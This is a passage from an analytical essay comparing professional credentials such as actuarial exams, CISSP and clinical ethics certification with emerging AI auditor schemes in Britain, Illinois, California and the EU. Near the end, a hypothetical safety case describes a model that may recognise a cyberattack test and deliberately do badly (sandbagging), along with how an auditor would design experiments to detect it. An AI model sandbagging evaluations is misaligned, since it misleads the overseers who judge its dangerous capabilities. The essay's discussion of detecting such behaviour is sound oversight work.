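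Defenders can answer the objection about judgement by conceding that the exam tests only knowledge and arguing that nobody should advise a grieving family without that knowledge. This is a good argument for making the exam a minimum requirement, but it doesn't justify choosing between two consultants by their scores or assuming that someone who passes is good with families. Claire Horner, a clinical ethicist quoted in *More Than 300 Clinical Ethicists Have Earned HEC-C Credential*, called the exam "a good first step" but said it wasn't ready for hospitals to use as a measure of whether someone could perform a high-quality consultation.

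There appears to be no evidence that certified ethics consultants do better work than uncertified ones. Researchers have tried to measure the effects of consultation itself. In a randomised trial of 551 intensive-care patients, published in 2003, Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues found that offering ethics consultations didn't change how many patients died, but those who died spent fewer days in hospital and on ventilators. A certifier could compare certified and uncertified consultants in the same way, though fewer days on a ventilator are a good result only if the patient wouldn't have wanted more.

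### Canada's Credentialed Evaluators

Programme evaluators assess whether job-training schemes and other programmes work. They come from economics, psychology, education and many other subjects. They have argued for decades about methods, and may disagree about what an evaluation is for. One evaluator might assign applicants to a job-training scheme by lottery and compare their earnings two years later, while another might interview participants and help the staff improve the scheme as it runs.

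The Canadian Evaluation Society introduced its Credentialed Evaluator designation in 2010, after several years of preparation. The federal government, a major customer for evaluations, was also looking for ways to raise standards. Applicants needed a graduate degree or a graduate certificate related to evaluation, two years of relevant work within the past ten, and evidence of education or experience in at least 70 per cent of the competencies listed in each of five areas. They wrote short statements explaining how they had gained each competency. The society had experienced evaluators review the applications instead of setting an exam.

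This arrangement suits a field divided over methods. An evaluator who runs lotteries and one who runs interviews can both describe how they chose a method, and neither has to pick the answer the other side would prefer. The arrangement also avoids the pressure of a timed test.

But reviewers learn mostly what candidates have studied and done, and little about how well they did it. Suppose an applicant writes that she designed a survey of 400 trainees and reported the results to the ministry. This could be true even if only 60 trainees replied and her report ignored the other 340. The reviewers would have to read the report to find out, which would bring back the cost of marking.

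A few hundred evaluators have earned the designation. Some Canadian clients treat it as an advantage when they award contracts, but evaluators can usually work without it. An outside team later evaluated the scheme, mainly by asking evaluators and other people involved for their views. Their answers can show whether the designation has made evaluators feel more professional or helped them find work, but not whether their evaluations have become more accurate. No study seems to have compared the evaluations themselves.

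The American Evaluation Association has been more hesitant than its Canadian counterpart. When it surveyed its members about certification in the late 1990s, they were divided. Blaine Worthen, who took part in that work, argued that evaluators would first have to agree on what competent evaluators can do and find a defensible way to test it. The association adopted a list of competencies only in 2018, and didn't attach a credential to it. Supporters of certification could complain that this took 20 years, during which anyone could call themselves an evaluator. But the association saved its members the fees and doesn't seem to have suffered from having no credential, and nobody has shown that evaluations improved faster in Canada.

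### Why exams work for actuaries

Actuaries calculate how much money an insurer or pension fund needs to cover future payments. The profession has used exams for well over a century, and since the 1890s in the United States. Becoming a fully qualified fellow usually takes years of study alongside a job, and often more than half the candidates fail a given exam. Employers commonly pay the fees, give candidates time to study, and raise their salaries when they pass.

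Much of the material in actuarial exams is easy to mark. Candidates in an early exam might have to calculate how likely an insurer is to receive more than 30 claims in a year if each of 1,000 customers independently has a 2 per cent chance of making one. Actuaries agree that the answer is a little over 1 per cent. Later exams require more judgement, but they build on shared mathematics that changes slowly.

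An actuary's estimates can also eventually be checked against actual claims. If an actuary sets aside $50 million for future claims and the insurer ends up paying $80 million, everyone can see the gap, though it may take ten years to appear and may be partly due to bad luck. If an alignment researcher wrongly declares a model safe, the mistake might also be discovered eventually, but by then it could be too late to learn much from it.

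American law adds to the demand. Since 1974 most traditional company pension schemes have needed an actuary enrolled with the federal government to certify their funding, and enrolment requires exams. The profession had already been setting exams for about 80 years, so employers evidently found them useful before the law required them.

Even for actuarial exams, it is hard to find strong evidence that passing makes someone better at the job. Almost everyone in a senior actuarial post has passed, so there are few people to compare them with. The exams are clearly relevant to the work, which is a reasonable argument for them, but their long survival isn't independent evidence of how well they predict job performance.

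### What separates adoption from failure

| Credential or test | Is the knowledge stable? | Can others see who does good work? | Who asks for it? | Take-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's aptitude test | Yes, mostly general reasoning | Partly | Many employers, each separately | Perhaps 700,000 people in 1967 |
| Certificate in Data Processing | No | Partly | Few employers | 15,115 certificates by 1976 |
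| Software engineering PE exam | Disputed | Partly | Very few employers or states | 81 candidates in five sittings |
| CISSP | Broad topics, yes; details, no | Poorly | Many employers and the US military | 191,036 holders in 2025 |
| HEC-C | Core rules, yes | Poorly | Few hospitals | More than 300 holders |
| Credentialed Evaluator | Mostly, but people dispute the methods | Poorly | Some clients, as an advantage | A few hundred holders |
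| Actuarial fellowship | Yes | Yes, after some years | Employers and the law | Most senior actuaries |

The ratings in the middle columns are rough judgements. Of the factors rated, demand matches take-up most closely. Employers supported all three widely used tests, while the other four had little demand from employers or the law. Stable knowledge seems to help, because it lets a certificate keep its meaning for longer, but the ethics certification attracted few candidates even though the field had a stable core of rules. The CISSP became widely used without visible results, so adoption doesn't depend on them. They matter much more for finding out whether the people who pass are competent.

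The gap between the CISSP and the clinical ethics certification is much smaller as a share of each field than in number of holders. ISC2 estimated in 2024 that about 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity worldwide, so about 3.5 per cent of them hold a CISSP. Three hundred certified ethicists are about 1 per cent of Fox's 29,000 consultants, most of whom do the work only occasionally. In a field as small as alignment, 300 holders could include a large share of the people whom funders want to assess.

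If demand had nothing to do with take-up, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three tests with the strongest demand were also the three most widely used. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the seven cases are not a random sample and it is easy to rate demand as strong after learning that a test caught on. Take-up may also create demand, since employers can't insist on a certificate that hardly anyone has. Many other certificates probably failed and left too little record to study, and some of them may have had early support from employers.

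## Certificates and registers for AI auditors and safety practitioners

Most of the failed certificates were ones that nobody demanded. Governments may now create that demand in AI. An AI auditor checks an AI system, or how a company manages it, against a set of requirements, much as a financial auditor checks accounts against accounting rules. From 2028 Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and from 2029 California will bar unregistered auditors from some work. Nobody seems to be building a similar scheme for alignment researchers.

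### Why Britain is starting with individuals

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is a plan for the British market in AI assurance, which means measuring, evaluating and reporting how trustworthy AI systems are. An estimated 12,500 people in Britain do this work, but the government couldn't tell how good their services were. The quality of existing certificates was also hard to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

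Suppose a bank hires a firm to check whether its loan software treats women fairly. The government considered three ways to reassure the bank. The people who run the check could hold a certificate or appear on a professional register, their method could carry a quality mark, or the firm could be accredited.

The government decided against quality marks for methods, at least for now. Assurance firms often combine several methods to suit a client, and the technical standards are new. A quality mark might suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, and it would make a firm slower to adopt a better method. In a comparable scheme for IT security products, approval takes six months to a year on average. Writing one set of requirements for accrediting the firms themselves would also be hard, because their services vary so much.

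The remaining option was to certify individuals. Certified staff would help a firm win business, newcomers would have a recognised way into the field, and BCS, the British professional body for computing, was already calling for registration. But the UK government also thought it was too early to set up a regulated professional body.

The argument about false consensus applies to exams too. The bank's software could approve equal shares of men and women, or equal shares of the men and women who would repay, but it usually can't do both if repayment rates differ. An examiner who accepts only one of these as "fair" falsely implies a consensus, just as a quality mark would. Certifying people does have one clear advantage, since an auditor can learn a new method without waiting for anyone to approve it.

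The government also worked with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute, to find out what AI auditors need to know. Every auditor needs to understand risks, regulation and ethics, and to judge a system's wider effects on society. Auditors who examine a company's governance need more skill in leadership and strategy, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. A single exam would therefore match neither job very well, which is also the problem with the averaged alignment blueprint. Firms mostly train their own auditors, because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use.

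The roadmap's vocabulary can also mislead. It describes "professional certification" as a chance to develop expertise in a subject, and "professional registration" as an assessment of the skills someone already has. By the Institute for Credentialing Excellence's definitions, what the roadmap calls certification is closer to a certificate, and what it calls registration is closer to certification. A client who hears that an auditor is "certified" under a future British scheme should ask whether the auditor took a course or passed an independent assessment.

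### The consortium's first year

In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to develop the new profession. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), BCS chairs it, and techUK, a trade association for technology companies, leads its industry advisory group. In its first year the consortium will write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills each assurance role requires. It will also work out what information auditors need from their clients. Certification will come later, and techUK expects it to start with AI auditing, the most mature part of the market.

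A year after the roadmap, techUK's *One year on* reported that work on all three tasks was under way. The consortium doesn't appear to have published a syllabus, an exam format or a pass mark.

It makes sense to write the skills framework before the exam, because the exam needs an agreed account of the job. But the organisations in charge have interests of their own. BCS already registers IT professionals and could gain from registering more. techUK represents companies that build and buy AI, some of which will be the auditors' clients. To meet the draft ISO/IEC standard, the consortium would have to show that none of these interests predominates.

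As evidence of public support, BCS can cite a survey reported by the Engineering Council, which regulates British engineers' professional titles. In it, 82 per cent of respondents wanted registration for IT professionals in high-impact AI roles. But software engineers also supported licensing in a survey, and then hardly any of them took the exam. It would be more useful to ask companies whether they would pay more for a registered auditor.

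Britain, at least, has enough potential candidates to test whether an exam predicts later performance. If 5 per cent of its 12,500 assurance workers took one, researchers would have 625 scores to compare with performance, more than three times the number needed to detect a correlation of 0.2 reliably.

### What Illinois requires

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed the state's AI safety law on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had transparency and safety laws for large AI developers, but Illinois went further by requiring annual independent audits.

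The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit rule to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework, a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the rules about this framework, including the requirement to carry out its own plan.

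The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier (the most advanced) models. The audit report must list everyone involved, and the lead auditor must sign it. The audit rules don't require any of these people to have passed an exam or hold a licence.

A large accounting firm that has had two safety specialists under contract for a year might compete for an audit with a new company whose four founders used to design tests of dangerous capabilities at an AI laboratory. The founders may well know more, but they have never employed anybody, so the accounting firm fits the law's wording better. The law doesn't specify how to demonstrate competence, and the developer that chooses the firm will have to be the first to judge it.

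### California's register

California's AB 1405 looks stricter. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering, so registration has the legal effect of a licence. Covered audits are audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law.

Registration involves no test of competence, though, unlike a medical licence. Auditors give the state their contact details, any certifications they hold, their standard procedures and a description of up to 500 words. They must also explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The state publishes this information with a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. A client could use the register to find an auditor and see which standards it says it follows, but not to learn how good its work is.

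The law requires the people on an audit to "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills. This makes sense, since one person might trace records, another check computer security and a third design experiments, and none of them could do all three. The audit firm first judges its own team, and the state can investigate if somebody complains. The state can also adopt further standards of competence, so it could presumably add an exam without a new law.

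Licensed accountants have an easier route, because they meet the law's rules on independence and competence if they follow their own profession's rules. Those rules cover professional competence, so an accountant who knew nothing about AI shouldn't accept the work. But passing an accountancy exam is poor evidence that someone can tell whether a test of an AI model was well designed.

Cost could keep small firms out. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, gives an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running the scheme. If fees from 100 registered auditors covered the full cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. The final version may cost less, and the state can charge less than the full cost, but even a tenth of that fee would deter a freelance researcher.

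### A voluntary mark for audit organisations

California passed SB 813 alongside AB 1405. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors the state will designate as expert in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether an applicant has "personnel with sufficient technical expertise". It must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies, and these groups could help define "sufficient".

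No developer has to hire a designated organisation. An early draft of the law, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given developers a strong reason to do so. Private bodies would have certified AI models. In a lawsuit over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. That seems wise while nobody knows how accurate the audits will be, but it will probably weaken demand for the designation.

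### Europe's qualified evaluators

The European Union asks for something closer to research experience. Its voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers of the most advanced models generally have independent evaluators test those models in addition to testing them internally.

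An external evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk in question, skill and experience in testing models, proper information security, and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets it sees. The code also lists typical qualifications for people on evaluation teams, any one of which may be enough:

- a relevant doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent experience in research or engineering;
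- having designed a test method for the risk that is widely used, or that has been published and peer-reviewed;
- three years' work in a relevant field or, where the field is new, equivalent experience from study or related work.

The last option is open to self-taught people. The engineer in Seoul might qualify without a doctorate after a third year of study. The test-method option is probably the best evidence of ability, because other researchers have examined the method or chosen to use it, but few people could meet it. The work-experience option has the same weakness as the CISSP's experience requirement.

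Developers can also go ahead without an outside evaluator if they can't find a qualified one. They must start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough. The exception is realistic, given how few evaluators exist. But a developer that defines "qualified" very narrowly is more likely to find nobody, so an independent list of competent evaluators would be useful.

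Building such a list with an exam would be hard. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would fall under these rules. If each used ten outside evaluators and none worked for two developers, there would be 50 to 150 evaluators, too few for a decent study of whether exam scores predict performance.

| Scheme | Who has to be competent | Who judges it first | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
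| UK certification | Individuals | Not yet decided | After the consortium's first tasks |
| Illinois audits | The audit firm | The developer hiring it | From 2028 |
| California register | The audit team as a whole | The audit firm | From 2029 |
| California verification organisations | The organisation | A state agency | Criteria due by 2028 |
| EU code of practice | The evaluators | The developer | Published in July 2025 |

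Only Britain plans to assess individuals, and its scheme may not be ready when the first Illinois audits begin. If it isn't, developers will have to choose auditors by reputation and past work, as funders already choose alignment researchers.

### Certificates on sale or in preparation

Individuals can already buy credentials with "AI safety" or "AI governance" in the name.

| Credential | Exam | Entry rules | Main subjects |
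|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) | 60 multiple-choice questions in 120 minutes; pass mark 80% | Compulsory course, no earlier qualification | AI basics, governance, cloud and data security |
| AI Governance Professional (AIGP) | 100 multiple-choice questions | None | AI law, risk management, governing how AI is built and used |
| ISC2's AI security certification | Not yet decided | Probably some cybersecurity experience | Securing AI systems and managing AI threats |

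**TAISE** comes from Northeastern University and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. According to the Alliance's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate*, candidates pay $795 for a ten-module course and two exam attempts. They can't take the exam without buying the course, so TAISE is a certificate in the strict sense, not a certification.

The exam has six questions on each module, and candidates need 48 correct answers out of 60. The pass mark appears to apply only to the total, so someone could get all 12 questions on two modules wrong and still pass. One of those could be "Introduction to AI Security and Safety", the only module with safety in its title. The second attempt also makes the exam easier to pass. Someone who would get 75 per cent of all such questions right has about a 23 per cent chance of passing on one attempt, but about a 41 per cent chance of passing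 within two.

The course could still be useful to a manager who has to introduce AI at a hospital and may well need to know about data protection and cloud security. But the syllabus hardly overlaps with alignment research, and "expert" is a strong word for a certificate that requires no experience. The Cloud Security Alliance says the certificate "validates your ability" to lead the safe development of AI, but offers no evidence on the certificate's page that people who pass do this better than people who fail.

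**AIGP** is the AI governance credential of the IAPP, an association that began with privacy professionals. It is a certification because people can take the exam without a course and have to renew the credential. It suits lawyers and compliance staff, who need to know which rules apply to a system and what records a company should keep. There doesn't seem to be a published study of whether AIGP holders do this work better than others. The British roadmap mentions AIGP as a possible source of some of the skills an AI auditor needs, but concludes that there is no clear route into the job.

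**ISC2**, which runs the CISSP, announced an AI security certification in July 2026. Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* reports that ISC2 had not yet decided what the certification would cover or who it was for, but expected to decide both within five months. It was looking for volunteers to write questions and hoped to start trials in early 2027. ISC2 had already added AI questions to all nine of its existing certifications, but members and employers kept asking for a separate one. Employers already use ISC2's certificates to screen applicants, an advantage the software engineering exam lacked, so an AI security certificate could become common within a few years whether or not anyone shows that it identifies capable people.

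### Why an audit is easier to examine than research

Suppose a developer's safety framework contains this rule: "We will test the final version of each model for help with biological weapons before we release it." The developer's records show that it tested a model on 2 March and trained it further on 5 March. It released the model on 10 March without testing the final version. An auditor should notice this, and two competent markers would almost certainly agree that the developer broke the rule.

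A certifier could build an exam from such cases. Candidates might get a framework and 40 records, ten of which break a rule. A candidate who flagged every record would find all ten faults, so the scoring has to penalise false alarms. If each real fault earned one point and each false alarm lost a third of a point, flagging everything would score zero, because the 30 false alarms would cancel the ten points. The certifier would know every answer because it had planted the faults, as the makers of the OSCP exam plant hidden files. The TASTE experiment, by contrast, had no hidden correct answer for the ten researchers to find.

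The auditor compares the records with a written rule, and the marker uses the same rule to decide what the auditor should have found. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when there is a standard or a defined set of expectations. An open research question has no such rule. The theorist who is trying to define what it means for an AI to accept being switched off can't check his definition against an agreed one, because his job is to produce it.

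An audit exam would share one weakness of the OSCP, which is that candidates would know there was something to find. The certifier could address this by including some sets of records with no faults. Candidates would also need supervision, because a language model might compare 40 records with a framework in minutes. For the same reason, human auditors may soon spend less time on this kind of checking.

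### Who relies on the result?

A funder who hires an alignment researcher suffers if the researcher is incompetent, but a company that hires an auditor may be happy with a careless one. If 20 auditors hold the same certificate and one of them rarely finds problems, a developer in a hurry has a reason to choose that one, and other people bear the risk if the developer's model is dangerous.

The usual argument for licensing is stronger for auditors than for researchers because the public relies on an audit but can't choose the auditor or judge the work. A weak researcher can mislead people too, but other researchers can usually read the paper and repeat the experiment. Under the Illinois law, developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the published audit report, so outsiders often won't be able to repeat an audit.

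An exam of competence wouldn't stop a capable auditor from being lenient. Illinois deals with this by forbidding financial ties between auditor and developer, as well as payment that depends on the result. California has similar rules but relaxed one of them. An early version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the company later still has a reason to please it.

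### Where auditing becomes research

Some audits will involve assessing a safety case as well as checking records. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways, and AI developers have begun to adapt the idea.

Suppose a developer argues that its new model can't carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. In testing, the model attempted 50 simulated attacks and succeeded in 3, or 6 per cent. The developer had set a limit of 10 per cent, so it concludes that the model is safe to release.

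An auditor can check whether the company tested the right version of the model, counted the successes correctly and set the limit before seeing the results. An exam could test these skills, as well as whether a candidate notices that 50 attempts are too few. With 3 successes, the true rate could be from about 1 to 17 per cent, so the company hasn't shown that it is below 10 per cent.

The auditor can't solve the next problem from the records alone. In 12 of the 47 failed attempts, the model gave up after one error, although it routinely recovers from such errors in ordinary programming. It may have recognised the test and deliberately done badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or the testing software may have cut it off. To find out, the auditor has to design an experiment, perhaps repeating the 12 attempts without the software's time limit. If the model still gives up, sandbagging becomes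 more likely, but the auditor would need further experiments to be sure. This is the same kind of work that the experimental researcher did during her week with the lie detector.

Two good auditors could also disagree about whether simulated attacks are good evidence about real ones. One may think real networks are harder to attack because people defend them, while the other may expect a criminal with a month and better software to get far more out of the model. Different expectations like these also divided the researchers in TASTE. A certifier could avoid some of this disagreement by asking candidates to find the weakest step in a safety case instead of asking whether the model is safe.

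How much of this judgement an auditor needs depends on the rules. In Illinois, an auditor could do much of the job by comparing what the developer did with what it promised in its framework. A developer with a weak framework could then get a clean report, because the law lets it choose its own risk thresholds. METR has published an example framework with sections on safety margins and on how a developer decides that a risk is acceptable. An auditor can easily confirm that a developer has written such sections, but only someone who understands the research can judge whether the margin is wide enough.

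The European code requires more of this understanding. Its evaluators have to run tests that are scientifically sound, bring out everything the model can do and reduce the risk of sandbagging. An exam could confirm that evaluators know what these requirements mean. But a developer would have to look at their earlier evaluations to judge whether they can meet the requirements with an unfamiliar model, which is close to what a funder asks about an alignment researcher. These rules allow expertise to be spread across a team, so a certified auditor who checks the records could work with an uncertified researcher who has caught a model sandbagging before.
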